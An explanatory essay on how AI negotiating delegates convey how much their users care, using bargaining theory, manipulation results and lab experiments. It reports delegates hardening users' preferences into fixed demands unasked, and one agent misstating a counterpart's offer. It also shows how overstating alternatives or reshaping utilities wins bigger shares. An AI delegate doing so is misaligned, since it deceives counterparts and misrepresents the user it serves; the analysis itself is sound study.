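# How AI delegates should represent the intensity of their users' preferences

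## What it means for a delegate to say how much its user cares

An AI delegate is a software agent, now usually built on a large language model, that negotiates, trades or votes for one person, its user (the "principal" in economics). The delegate has to tell another party, or some shared procedure, what the user wants and how much the user wants it, which is the intensity of the preference. A delegate can amplify an intensity, reporting it as greater than the user's own, or damp it, reporting it as smaller.

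Suppose a brother and sister, Tom and Mara, own a cottage together. The family rota gives Tom the second week of August, but Mara would like it. The roof also needs repair, and they have not agreed how to split the bill. Both leave the matter to their delegates, and Mara's delegate writes to Tom's that she "really needs" that week. This could mean that the week matters more to Mara than to Tom, that she would pay more of the roof bill to get it, or that she has nowhere else to go. It could also be a bluff. Tom's delegate should respond differently in each case, but it cannot tell from the message which one applies.

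Mara may never find out what her delegate wrote. In the bargaining experiment of *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a user can read the delegate's rationale but cannot veto or change its decision. Users had more control in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), where language-model agents haggled over things like used cars and service contracts. A user who was present had to consent to the final deal, but even then did not see the messages between the two agents. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) describes whether personal delegates can represent their users faithfully to other agents as a central question of trust. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for users, concludes that reaching an agreement does not prove that an agent represented its user faithfully.

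### Rankings and numbers

The least a delegate can pass on is a ranking. Mara, for example, likes the second week best, then the third, then the fourth. Economists call such preferences ordinal. Numbers can represent the ranking, but any numbers in the right order will do, so arithmetic on them is meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example. Two outcomes with ordinal values of 2 and 4 average 3, while two others with values of 0 and 5 average 2.5, so the first pair looks better. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps all four outcomes in the same order but raises the second pair's average to 5, so the second pair now looks better.

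With cardinal preferences, the differences between the numbers are meaningful too. Such numbers are hard to get. Mara could rate the second week 7 out of 10, but it is hard to say what would make 7 right and 6 wrong. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, avoided this problem by looking at choices between lotteries.

The encyclopedia's example is a person who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We assign Amsterdam, the worst option, a value of 0 and Cardiff, the best, a value of 1. The person then chooses between Bangkok for certain and a ticket that wins Cardiff with probability *p* and Amsterdam otherwise. They take the ticket when *p* is close to 1 and Bangkok when it is close to 0, and at some probability in between they do not mind which they get. If that probability is 3/4, then Bangkok has a value of 3/4,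 because the ticket is worth 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0. Someone who would swap Bangkok for a ticket with a very small chance of Cardiff evidently thinks Bangkok is hardly better than Amsterdam.

The method assumes that a person can compare any two lotteries, that their preferences never run in a circle, that a point of indifference always exists, and that replacing one prize in a lottery with another they like equally leaves the lottery just as good. Under those assumptions, every lottery is equivalent to some chance of getting the best outcome rather than the worst. The person prefers the lottery with the higher chance, which equals the average of its prizes' values, weighted by their probabilities.

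The lotteries don't determine where the scale starts or how big its steps are. If we give Amsterdam a 1 and Cardiff a 5, Bangkok has to get a 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. The numbers 1, 4 and 5 describe this person as well as 0, 3/4 and 1 do, much as Fahrenheit and Celsius describe the same temperatures. In general, Nash (1950) notes in *The Bargaining Problem* that if a function *u* represents someone's preferences, then so does *au* + *b*, for any positive *a*.

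This freedom is harmless for one person but a real problem for two. Suppose that Mara and Tom both have these holiday preferences, and one of them will get a trip to Cardiff and the other a trip to Bangkok. If both are on the 0-to-1 scale, the total is 1.75 whoever gets Cardiff. If Tom is on the 1-to-5 scale and Mara stays on the 0-to-1 scale, the total is 5.75 when Tom gets Cardiff and 5 when Mara does. If Mara is on the larger scale instead, the totals swap. Neither person's preferences have changed. Their choices between lotteries could be identical even if one of them is thrilled by Cardiff and the other is merely resigned to it.

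Agreeing on a zero does not make two people's utilities comparable. Nash sets the value of no deal at zero for both sides and points out that each person's unit of utility is still arbitrary. Lottery choices alone cannot determine the unit, and economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether some other kind of evidence could.

Rankings alone are nearly useless when two parties bargain over a continuous range of possible deals, such as every way of splitting a bill. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, reports a result that Lloyd Shapley proved in 1969. If the outcome may depend only on the two parties' rankings, and not on the numbers used to represent them, the only possible rules are dictatorship by one side and a rule that always ends in no deal. Many ranking-only rules exist when the list of options is finite, but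 much ordinary bargaining is over money or time, where the outcome has to depend on some information about intensity.

### Four things that caring strongly can mean

Most listeners would probably take "Mara really needs the week" to mean that the week matters more to her than to Tom on a common scale. This is the awkward interpretation, because no pattern in Mara's own choices between lotteries can confirm it.

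The sentence could instead be about issue weights, which compare Mara only with herself. It would then claim that the week matters more to her than the roof bill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes the usual model with the example of choosing a design for a building. The model scores each design separately on cost, sustainability, looks and fire safety, then adds up the scores with a weight for each. This requires strong assumptions of independence between the issues, which can easily fail. For example, the roof will matter more to Mara if she is the one sleeping under it that week. Where the assumptions hold, the weights are relative, so a delegate that raises the weight on the week has to lower the weight on the bill. Tom's delegate can then test the claim by asking Mara to pay more for the roof.

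Curvature is how quickly extra gains lose their value. Suppose the value to Mara of a share *t* of the week is √*t*, a form that Kıbrıs uses for a cautious bargainer. Half the week then gives her about 71% of the value of the whole week. A coin toss for all or nothing is worth only 50%, the same as a guaranteed quarter of the week. If the value were *t* instead, she would be indifferent between half the week and the coin toss. This is why economists read curvature as an attitude to risk. The everyday phrase "caring a lot" describes curvature poorly, because a person with strong curvature cares intensely about getting something but much less about getting everything.

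Finally, how much Mara needs a deal depends on what she gets without one. If the talks fail, the rota stands, Tom keeps his week, and Mara rents a similar cottage nearby for $600. If there were nothing to rent, she would need the deal far more, without liking the week itself any better.

A delegate can distort any one of these without distorting the others. Suppose Mara moderately wants the week, cares about it roughly as much as the bill, values each extra day slightly less than the one before, and can rent elsewhere for $600. Each of the messages below would misrepresent her.

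| What the message concerns | Amplified | Damped |
|---|---|---|
| Overall scale | "This week means far more to Mara than it ever could to Tom." | "She has no strong feelings about any of this." |
| Issue weight of the week | "The week is everything to her. The bill is a detail." | "Her real concern is the bill." |
| Curvature | "A couple of days is what counts. More would add almost nothing." | "Every day is worth as much as the last. She'd toss a coin for the lot." |
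| Need for a deal | "Without the cottage she has no holiday at all." | "She has somewhere cheaper lined up and is happy to walk away." |

Damping is sometimes the self-serving move. On the last row, a hard bargainer would normally damp, because a counterpart who thinks Mara has no good alternatives can hold out for more. So "she really needs it" may win sympathy if Tom's delegate interprets it as a claim about scale, but it may cost her money if the delegate interprets it as a claim about her alternatives.

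### Where a distortion comes from

The simplest source of exaggeration is the user's instruction. Mara tells her delegate to say she is desperate for the week, and it does. The exaggeration is hers, even if the delegate is wrong to repeat it.

Sometimes the delegate distorts its user's preferences as a strategy, without being asked to. Pan and colleagues measured a form of this called preference hardening, in which the agent presents something its user would merely like as a fixed requirement. For example, "Mara would prefer the second week" becomes "Mara can only do the second week". The tactic has long been familiar in bargaining theory, because a negotiator whose position looks fixed can force the other side to give way. Because some fixed positions are genuine instructions from the user, the researchers singled out the cases where the agent had hardened a preference.

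The third source is the delegate's error about the user. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees chatted for about five minutes with the company's model Claude about what they like to read, and agents running on Claude then traded books for them. The agents' rankings of ten books agreed with the employees' own on 61% of pairs, where guessing would get about half. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for so short a conversation, which seems fair. But the agents still got 39% of pairs wrong, and they were only ranking the books, not judging how strongly the employees preferred one to another. The market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they served, and a delegate that knows Mara this little will misreport her preferences even if it is scrupulously honest.

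The three are hard for a counterpart to tell apart. Pan and colleagues describe an agent that told its counterpart it had raised its offer by $1,000, when the counterpart had gone from $10,800 to $11,000. The researchers class this as a misunderstanding, though it could pass for a bluff. The remedy still depends on the cause. A longer interview would help an agent that doesn't know its user well enough, but it wouldn't stop a user who wants to exaggerate.

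A user may have no settled intensity for a delegate to get wrong, which complicates calling a report an error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps in a person's preferences that reflection would fill from gaps that nothing will fill. It also reports a view on which people construct their overall preferences when someone elicits them. If that view is right, a delegate partly creates its user's preferences by asking about them. If a form requires a number and Mara has none, any number her delegate enters will add information that didn't come from her.

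### The same exaggeration under different rules

Explaining what a distortion does requires four more terms. The disagreement point is what each side gets if there is no deal. Kıbrıs stresses that either side can bring it about alone by refusing, whereas an agreement takes both. A user's reservation value is the worst terms the user would accept. If Mara is to pay Tom for his week, hers is $600, the price of the cottage nearby. Suppose Tom would give up the week for $200 or more. Any price between $200 and $600 then leaves both better off than the rota does.

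An outcome is Pareto efficient when no available alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. Selling Mara the week at any price in that range is efficient, and leaving the rota as it is wastes $400 of possible gains. Suppose Mara's delegate understates her need and says she will not pay more than $300. If Tom's delegate believes it, the price will fall between $200 and $300, and the lie will probably have saved her money. If Mara's delegate had said $150 and stuck to it, the talks would have collapsed and both users would have lost out.

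A procedure is strategy-proof if no participant can gain by reporting falsely. Haggling fails this test. Letting Mara pick her week first and Tom pick from what is left passes, but only because it ignores how much either of them cares. Nash's original theory avoids the problem by assuming that each bargainer fully knows the other's preferences, which leaves nothing to misreport, but delegates do not have that knowledge.

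How much a user gains or loses from a false report depends on how the procedure uses it. Kıbrıs works through an example in which the European Union and a country that wants to join negotiate a tariff *t* between 0 and 1. The Union wants a low tariff and values a deal at 1 − *t*, while the candidate wants a high one and values a deal at *t*. If they reach no deal, both get 0. A rule that equalises the two sides' gains sets the tariff at 1/2, as does Nash's rule, which maximises the product of the gains.

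A delegate that wanted the Union to seem twice as keen might double the Union's numbers, to 2(1 − *t*). Nash's rule still gives 1/2, because the choice of unit doesn't affect it. The equalising rule moves the tariff to 2/3, which is worse for the Union, because the Union's gains now count as twice as large and it takes a higher tariff to make the candidate's gains equal to them. A rule that picks the largest total gives the Union everything it wanted, because the total is now 2 − *t*, which is highest at a tariff of zero.

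The same exaggeration is therefore useless, self-defeating or decisive, depending on the rule applied to it. In the cottage case there is no rule, only another delegate reading a sentence that contains "really needs". No formula gives the effect of that sentence, so it has to be found by experiment.

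## Dividing a sum of money under Nash's bargaining rule

In the tariff example, doubling the Union's numbers had no effect under Nash's rule. The rule blocks this crudest kind of exaggeration, but delegates can still change the outcome by exaggerating in other ways, one of which costs the user money.

Suppose a neighbour offers $100 to keep a boat on the cottage's lawn, and Tom and Mara have to agree how to divide the money. If they can't, the neighbour goes elsewhere and they get nothing. Each delegate reports how much each possible amount is worth to its user, and a shared procedure applies Nash's rule to these reports.

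### Four axioms and a product

Nash derived the rule from four axioms, which Roth and Malouf (1982) state formally in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*. The agreement should be Pareto efficient. If the two sides' positions are interchangeable, they should gain equally (symmetry). Removing possible agreements other than the chosen one should not change the choice (independence of irrelevant alternatives). Changing the units or the zero of one person's utilities should not change the agreement (scale invariance).

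Only one rule satisfies all four. Under that rule, the two sides choose the agreement that gives the largest product of their gains, where each side's gain is what it gets from the agreement minus what it would get without a deal.

The proof starts with the agreement that has the largest product and rescales both people's utilities so that failing to agree is worth 0 to each and this agreement is worth 1 to each. Every other possible agreement must then give the two of them a total of at most 2, because if one gave more, a lottery that mixed a little of it with the agreement at (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The next step enlarges the problem to include all pairs of utilities that total 2 or less. This larger problem is symmetric, so symmetry and efficiency select (1, 1). Since (1, 1) is also available in the smaller problem, independence selects it there too, and scale invariance carries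 the result back to the original units.

If Mara's delegate multiplies all her numbers by 1,000, every product becomes 1,000 times larger, so the same division still has the largest product. If it adds 1,000 to all of them, the value of no deal also rises by 1,000, and the subtraction cancels the change. A delegate therefore gains nothing by exaggerating the overall scale of its user's preferences, but the rule also ignores true differences in scale, such as when the money means far more to Mara than to Tom.

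### The first dollars

The shape of Mara's numbers does matter. Say Tom values money linearly, so that *x* dollars are worth *x* to him, and Mara's delegate reports that *y* dollars are worth *y* to the power *a*. With *a* = 1 she is just like Tom. With *a* = 0.5, she has the same square-root curve as she did for shares of the week, so her first $25 are worth as much to her as the other $75. That is roughly how a delegate would put "the first few dollars really matter" into numbers. The rule then looks for the *x* that maximises

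*x* × (100 − *x*)^*a*

Setting the derivative to zero gives 100 − *x* = *ax*, so Tom gets $100/(1 + *a*) and Mara gets the rest. She gets $50 if *a* is 1, but only $33.33 if *a* is 0.5.

If Tom and Mara each have $50, one more dollar raises Tom's value by 2%, while losing a dollar lowers Mara's by only about 1%, because she already has the dollars she supposedly cares about most. Moving a dollar from Mara to Tom therefore raises the product of their values. Further transfers keep raising it until Tom has $66.67, when a dollar changes each person's value by 1.5%.

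Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed the best-known rival rule in 1975. It gives each side the same fraction of the most that side could gain, and as with Nash's rule, rescaling either side's utilities doesn't change the result. With *a* = 0.5, Mara gets $38.20 and Tom gets $61.80, which gives each of them 61.8% of the value they would get from the whole $100.

| Exponent that Mara's delegate reports | Mara's share, Nash | Mara's share, Kalai–Smorodinsky |
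|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| 0.5 | $33.33 | $38.20 |
| 0.25 | $20.00 | $27.55 |

Zhang and Zhang (2014) give the mirror image of the middle row in *An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property*. Their player B values a share of a cake at the square of its size, and gets 66.7% of the cake under Nash's rule and 61.8% under Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Taking the square root of B's numbers doesn't change how B ranks the shares, but both rules then split the cake equally.

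Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved the general result in 1981. Under either rule, you do better if your opponent is replaced by someone who ranks outcomes the same way but whose utility function has stronger curvature (is more concave, in economists' terms). Kıbrıs (2002) notes in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* that later work extended the finding to larger groups and to models that spell out the offers and counteroffers.

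The usual explanation is that concavity means aversion to risk, and a cautious bargainer accepts less for fear of losing the deal. *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes* (Volij and Winter, 2002) objects that the parties in the basic model divide a known sum with nothing left to chance, so any risk of breakdown has to come from outside the model. I think this is a fair objection to the interpretation, but it doesn't change the arithmetic. A delegate that stresses how badly Mara needs the first few dollars still lowers her share.

 

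### When both delegates shade their reports

A delegate that understands this will report a straighter curve than Mara's true one. Suppose her true exponent is 0.5. If her delegate reports *a* and Tom's reports *c*, Mara gets 100*a*/(*a* + *c*) dollars. This amount rises with *a* whatever *c* is, so her delegate gains by reporting an exponent above 0.5. Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian analysed this reporting game in 1979. According to Kıbrıs's summary, each side has a dominant strategy (one that is best whatever the other side does), which is to report the least concave function that represents its ranking. If the procedure accepts only concave functions and straight lines, both delegates report a straight line and the money is split equally.

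The equal split wastes nothing, but the delegates' reports no longer show how Tom and Mara value money. Honesty would also leave Mara worse off, since she would get only $33.33 if her delegate reported truthfully while Tom's reported a straight line.

Without the limit on acceptable reports, Mara's delegate could report an exponent of 2 and collect $66.67, and Tom's could answer with 3. Allowing lotteries would also end this race. Someone with an exponent of 2 prefers a coin toss for the whole $100 to a sure $50, and Nash's rule would give her the coin toss. To the real Mara, that toss is worth only as much as a sure $25, so she would do worse by lying than by reporting truthfully. Volij and Winter point out that two people who love risk always get this coin toss, however much they love it. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, objects to any rule that can rank a coin toss strictly above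 both of its outcomes, and would add up normalised utilities instead.

When there is only money to divide, everyone knows that both sides want more of it, so a delegate can lie only about curvature. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, studied the division of several goods at once. Suppose Tom and Mara each start with half of every good and trade at market prices. Sobel proved that any outcome of this market under their true preferences is also an equilibrium of the reporting game, meaning that neither delegate could do better by changing only its own report. This holds under both Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

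Kıbrıs shows that in these equilibria both sides misreport their preferences, declaring straight-line utilities whose slopes match the market prices. If the price of a cottage day is $60, both delegates say that a day is worth $60 to their users, whatever Tom and Mara really think. But neither side has a dominant strategy, and lying can also lead to outcomes that are inefficient by the parties' true preferences. Kıbrıs suggests that a planner could steer the parties towards the market outcome by accepting only straight-line reports.

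### Deals that can turn out worse than no deal

Caution is no longer a disadvantage when the agreement itself is a gamble. Suppose Tom and Mara divide 100 lottery tickets instead of $100. Each ticket gives its holder a 1% chance of a personal prize of $16, and a holder who doesn't win gets $4. If they fail to agree, each gets $5 for certain, so either could end up a dollar worse off by agreeing.

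On a scale where $4 is worth 0 and $16 is worth 1, the sure $5 that each person gets without a deal is worth 0.083 to Tom, who is neutral towards risk, and 0.118 to Mara, whose exponent is 0.5. Because Mara gives up more by signing, Nash's rule gives her 51.7 tickets to compensate. If the payment for no deal were $3, neither could regret signing, since even the worst outcome of the deal pays $4, and Mara would get 47.5 tickets.

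Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, showed that risk aversion can help a player when a possible agreement might leave them worse off than no deal, because a more cautious player needs better terms to accept it. For cases where the no-deal outcome is certain, they worked out when risk aversion helps, hurts or makes no difference.

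The result can also reverse when the parties don't know each other's attitude to risk. Osborne modeled such bargaining as a war of attrition and found that a bargainer may want to look more cautious than they are.

Nash's utilities also use one curve to represent both that Mara's first dollars matter most and that she dislikes gambling. Volij and Winter separated the two by using Menahem Yaari's theory of choice, in which money keeps a constant value and caution affects only how people weigh probabilities. Under that theory, two cautious bargainers split the money the same way however cautious they are. If both love risk, the one who becomes more cautious gains, which is the reverse of the standard result. A delegate would need to know which theory describes its user to predict how her dislike of gambling affects the split.

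### Overstating the value of no deal

Exaggerating the value of one's alternative to a deal is a much more natural lie than misreporting curvature, and Nash's rule rewards it directly. Suppose both users value money linearly and would get nothing without a deal, but their delegates claim that walking away is worth *t* dollars to Tom and *m* dollars to Mara. The rule gives each side its claim plus half of what remains of the $100, so Mara gets 50 + (*m* − *t*)/2. Each dollar of exaggeration earns her 50 cents, until the two claims add up to more than $100 and no division seems acceptable to both.

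| Tom's claimed alternative | Mara's claimed alternative | Tom gets | Mara gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $50 | $50 |
| $0 | $40 | $30 | $70 |
| $40 | $40 | $50 | $50 |
| $60 | $60 | $0 | $0 |

If Mara's delegate knew that Tom's would claim $30, its best claim would be $70, which would get her $70. Usually it has to guess. Suppose Tom's claim is equally likely to be $20 or $60. An honest report of zero then earns Mara $30 on average, and a claim of $40 earns her $50. A claim of $80 earns her $80 half the time and nothing the other half, for an average of $40. In this example, a moderate lie earns more than either honesty or a large lie, so the risk of losing the deal may not keep delegates honest.

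An honest mistake can do the same damage. The economist Dickinson models the no-deal outcome as a lottery and shows that bargainers who are optimistic about it are more likely to reach an impasse, because no split of the money looks better to both sides than the lottery. Pessimists reach agreement but get less of the money.

*Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (Aziz and Brown, 2020) proved that people can manipulate Nash's rule by lying even when they report only "like" or "do not like" for each item instead of a number. Its example has five people and five items. Each person receives shares that add up to one item, and a share can also stand for the probability of getting the whole item. The disagreement point gives each person a fifth of every item.

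The first and second people like only item 1, the third and fourth like only item 2, and the fifth likes the other three items. If everyone answers honestly, each of the first four people gets half of the item they like. If the second person falsely claims to like item 2 as well, an equal fifth of everything appears to be worth two fifths to this person instead of one fifth, so the rule has to give them more to produce the same gain over that equal share. The liar ends up with 11/20 of item 1 and a useless tenth of item 2. The first, third and fourth people each drop from 1/2 to 9/20 of the item they like, so together they lose three times what the liar gains.

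The disagreement point makes this lie possible. Aziz and Brown note that maximising the plain product of utilities, with nothing subtracted, resists manipulation when people can say only "like" or "do not like". It becomes open to manipulation once people can choose two numbers of their own to value the items. In another example, a person who values one item at 10 and the rest at 1 reports the rest at 8. This report understates how much better the favourite is, and it gets the person a bundle truly worth 10.375 instead of 10.

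### Postmen with phantom letters

Programs can be designed to lie in negotiations too, and in *Rules of Encounter*, Rosenschein and Zlotkin (1994) asked what rules would give designers no reason to do this. In one of their examples, two postmen can exchange letters before they set out. Each wants to walk as little as possible, and they choose the division of letters that gives the largest product of the two distances saved.

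A small example shows how a lie can work. Both postmen have a letter for each of two houses, on separate roads from the post office. The round trip is 8 miles to the near house and 12 to the far one, so a postman delivering to both would walk 20. If they take one house each, they save 12 and 8 miles, and they toss a coin for the near house, so each walks 10 miles on average. Now one postman falsely claims to have another letter, which only he may deliver, for a house a mile beyond the near one. Since he supposedly has to go that way already, the best division sends him down the near road, and he walks 8 miles.

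A phantom letter helps the liar only if nobody else has to carry it. If the liar must be ready to hand the letter over, it has to forge a decoy, and the plan backfires. The best division then gives the other postman the near house and the decoy, a 10-mile trip, while the liar walks 12 miles, because each of them appears to save 10 miles. *The case of the lying postman* proves that decoys never help the liar when the roads form a tree, meaning that there is only one route between any two places. However, hiding a real letter can help if the postmen can settle on a lottery between divisions.

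### What people do in the laboratory

People who bargain over money don't follow Nash's rule very closely. *Risk Aversion in Bargaining* (Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker, 1985) reports three experiments that tested the predictions about caution, and *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* (Roth, 1986) describes their design. The researchers first measured each person's attitude to risk with choices such as one between a sure $5 and a lottery that paid either $16 or $4. They then paired cautious people with bolder ones to bargain over lottery tickets. In one game the payment for failing to agree was higher than the lottery's small prize, and in the other it was lower. Theory predicts that the cautious player does better in the first game than in the second.

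The results supported the prediction only modestly, which isn't surprising for prizes of this size. In the ticket example above, the same change moved Mara's share by only about four tickets. In a later experiment, reported in *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant* (2014), Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl had one player negotiate a fixed payment while the other kept whatever remained of a sum of random size. The players who carried the risk were able to benefit from it.

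Scale invariance fares much worse. Rudy Nydegger and Guillermo Owen tested it in 1975 by asking ten pairs of students to divide 60 poker chips, worth one cent each to one player and two cents each to the other. Nash's rule predicts 30 chips each, because doubling one side's payoffs only changes the scale. All ten pairs chose 40 and 20, which gave each player 40 cents.

That experiment assumed that players' utilities matched the money. Roth and Malouf removed this assumption in a 1979 experiment, in which pairs typed messages to each other anonymously and divided lottery tickets. Each player could win only one prize or nothing, so attitudes to risk could not affect how they valued the tickets, and Nash's rule predicts an equal division whatever the prizes are. When one player's prize was $1.25 and the other's was $3.75, the eight pairs who knew only their own prizes came within a few tickets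 of an equal division. The 11 pairs who knew both prizes gave the player with the smaller prize about 67% of the tickets on average, less than the 75% needed to equalize expected winnings.

Scale invariance can fail even when players know only their own payoffs. In their 1982 experiment, Roth and Malouf had pairs divide chips under a visible constraint that each chip for the second player used up as much of the total as two chips for the first. Scale invariance predicts that the first player will end up 37.5 chips ahead. But players who knew only the value of their own chips settled on nearly equal numbers, with average gaps of about 2 to 7 chips.

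People evidently compare what each side gets, using whatever measure they can both see. A claim about stakes that would not affect the split under Nash's rule can therefore change what human counterparts accept, if they believe it.

The difficulty is getting the other player to believe what one's prize is worth, as Roth and Keith Murnighan found in 1982. In their experiment, one player could win $20 and the other $5, and they varied what each player knew about the prizes. When the $5 player knew both prizes, many pairs agreed to give that player 80% of the lottery tickets, which equalised expected winnings. But these players also failed to reach agreement more often, and Roth reports that the extra failures cancelled out the better terms. Bargaining failed most often, 33% of the time, when the $5 player knew both prizes, the $20 player knew only their own, and the $5 player had no way of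 knowing that. The $20 player sincerely doubted that the other prize was so small, and the $5 player could not tell that doubt from a bargaining ploy.

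## Choosing one option by adding up intensities

The utilitarian rule adds up everyone's utility for each option and picks the option with the largest total. Unlike Nash's rule, it takes into account whether a deal matters more to one side than to the other.

Suppose Tom and Mara have saved enough for one improvement to the cottage. They could build a sauna, a porch or a jetty, or do nothing this year. Each delegate rates the options from 0 to 10, and for now both delegates are honest.

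| | Sauna (A) | Porch (B) | Jetty (C) | Nothing (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 10 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Tom | 3 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 15 | 12 | 0 |

The porch wins, though it is nobody's favourite. But the totals make sense only if one of Tom's points is worth as much as one of Mara's. If it is worth *w* of hers, the sauna scores 10 + 3*w*, the porch 7 + 8*w* and the jetty 2 + 10*w*. The sauna then wins when *w* is below 0.6, and the jetty wins when *w* is above 2.5. Tom's delegate could get him the jetty by tripling all his numbers.

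### Can anyone compare two people's intensities?

In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins denied that comparisons of different people's satisfaction were scientific. Many economists favoured moving income from rich to poor because they thought an extra dollar meant more to a poor person. Robbins objected that nobody can measure a change in someone else's satisfaction, so no evidence could show that the poor person's gain exceeds the rich person's loss. He regarded that claim as a value judgement.

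Choices alone cannot show how strongly one person feels compared with another, as *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* notes. But people also judge each other's feelings from faces, words and circumstances, and Coakley (2015), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good*, argues that such comparisons are possible and that the difficulty is in knowing the answer. Rough knowledge can be enough. Amartya Sen pointed out that we can call the burning of Rome a loss overall without knowing exactly how much Nero enjoyed it. The porch is the best choice if one of Tom's points is worth anything from 0.6 to 2.5 of Mara's, and someone who knows them both could well be confident that the value is in that range.

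John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain assumptions, a group must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. His theorem assumes that the members and the group all have preferences over lotteries that meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for rationality, and that the group agrees with its members whenever they are unanimous.

The proof relies on lotteries. If every member is indifferent between two options, the group must be too, so the group's utility can depend only on the members' utilities. A coin toss between two options gives each member the average of their two utilities, and it must give the group the average of its own two. Only a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant, always meets this requirement.

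This is a strong argument for adding, but it doesn't resolve Robbins's objection. Peitler and Schlag (2024) note in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that Harsanyi did not identify the weights. The sauna, the porch and the jetty each win under some set of positive weights, so the theorem is compatible with choosing any of them.

The assumptions are also open to dispute. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* points out that the theorem applies only when probabilities are objective or agreed, but Tom and Mara might well disagree about whether a jetty would survive the winter ice. Sen and John Weymark questioned whether utilities derived from lotteries measure welfare at all, since they also reflect how much a person dislikes gambling.

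To find the weights, Harsanyi imagined an observer who has an equal chance of becoming Mara or Tom, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. An observer who follows the lottery conditions will rank the options by the average of the two utilities. This requires judging whether it would be worse to be Mara without her sauna or Tom without his jetty. Harsanyi thought that people's similar psychology and backgrounds made such judgements possible.

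The weak point in Harsanyi's theory, as Fleurbaey and Zuber describe it in *Fair Utilitarianism*, is that it needs every impartial observer to have the same preferences about which person to be. Many philosophers and economists doubt that they would. If both delegates tried the exercise and reached different weights, nothing in Harsanyi's theory would show which of them had made a mistake.

In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Hausman (1995) attacked the idea that a person's well-being consists in getting what they prefer. With rankings alone, two people have at most three positions in common: the top, the bottom and somewhere in between. With cardinal utilities, Hausman argued, the only way to compare preferences is the zero-one rule, which gives everyone's best outcome a 1 and everyone's worst a 0. He thought this rule unfair and concluded that a theory of well-being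 is untenable if it leaves no fair way to compare people.

Weintraub replied in a critical note that the arguments for the zero-one rule fail, and that the last step, if correct, would also refute other plausible theories of well-being. The claim that there is only one rule does look wrong, since several others use only people's utilities. But this doesn't help a delegate much, because the rules disagree with one another and Tom's and Mara's preferences don't determine which one to use.

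R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote in 1957 that two people seem to lack any "outside thing" against which both could measure their utilities. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) shows that such a thing would have to be a change to the world that comes in any amount *t* and raises each person's utility by exactly *t*, wherever they start. Cash would qualify if everyone valued each extra dollar at the same constant rate. When a common unit exists, a planner has grounds for adding the utilities measured in it, although Caradonna and Raines do not claim that these utilities capture what anyone feels.

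There is often more than one unit for comparing people's utilities. Caradonna and Raines prove that Harsanyi's sum, the zero-one rule and Nash's product all add up comparable utilities and differ only in the unit. Choosing between them takes a further economic or ethical judgement, so Robbins was at least partly right. Karni and Weymark openly defend the zero-one scale as a normative judgement about how to compare gains and losses.

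### Four common scales

| Scale | Number to add for option *x* | Who gains weight |
|---|---|---|
| Range | (*u*(*x*) − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest) | People with little at stake, and people who see every option as either good or bad |
| Variance | (*u*(*x*) − mean) ÷ standard deviation | People who care about a few options and hardly distinguish the rest |
| Just noticeable difference | *u*(*x*) ÷ smallest difference the person notices | People who notice fine differences |
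| Willingness to pay | Dollars the person would give for *x* | People with more money |

Range normalisation is the zero-one rule. In *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999), Dhillon and Mertens derived it from weakened versions of the conditions that Kenneth Arrow used in 1951 to prove that no acceptable rule for combining preferences exists. Arrow's independence condition, which is different from Nash's, requires that a group's choice between two options not depend on how its members feel about any others. Dhillon and Mertens dropped the part that stops the group from responding to intensity.

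Peitler and Schlag borrow an example from David Pearce to show why this part should be dropped. Four kindergarten children would each get 1,001 toys under one plan and 1,000 under another. A fifth child has a fatal illness, which only the second plan would cure. Four of the five prefer the first plan. We have to look at other possibilities, such as ones in which one of the four is the child who dies, to see that the four care very little and the fifth cares enormously.

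The scale guards against the crudest exaggeration because, as *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) points out, nobody can overshadow the others by reporting enormous numbers. But it also removes real differences in stakes. If Tom barely cares which of the four outcomes is chosen, his faint preference for the jetty still spans the whole scale and counts as much as Mara's longing for a sauna.

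The result also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose Tom's delegate adds a fifth option, selling the cottage, which Tom likes no better than doing nothing. Mara would hate it and puts it at −90 on her original scale. Rescaling her scores to fit the new option compresses the old ones to 10, 9.7, 9.2 and 9. The jetty now beats the porch by 19.2 to 17.7, although nobody wants to sell. A delegate that can add options can therefore change the result without lying about its user. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes this sensitivity to options that are worse for everyone, which Arrow had already recognized.

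A fixed list would prevent this. Scaling each decision separately can also produce circles, with A chosen over B, B over C and C over A. Peitler and Schlag show that one set of axioms leads to scaling over the available options and a slightly different set to scaling over every possible option. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, prefer the wider list because it allows some decisions to matter more to one person than to another. They admit that it is much harder to use, since someone has to know where a porch falls among everything that could happen to Mara.

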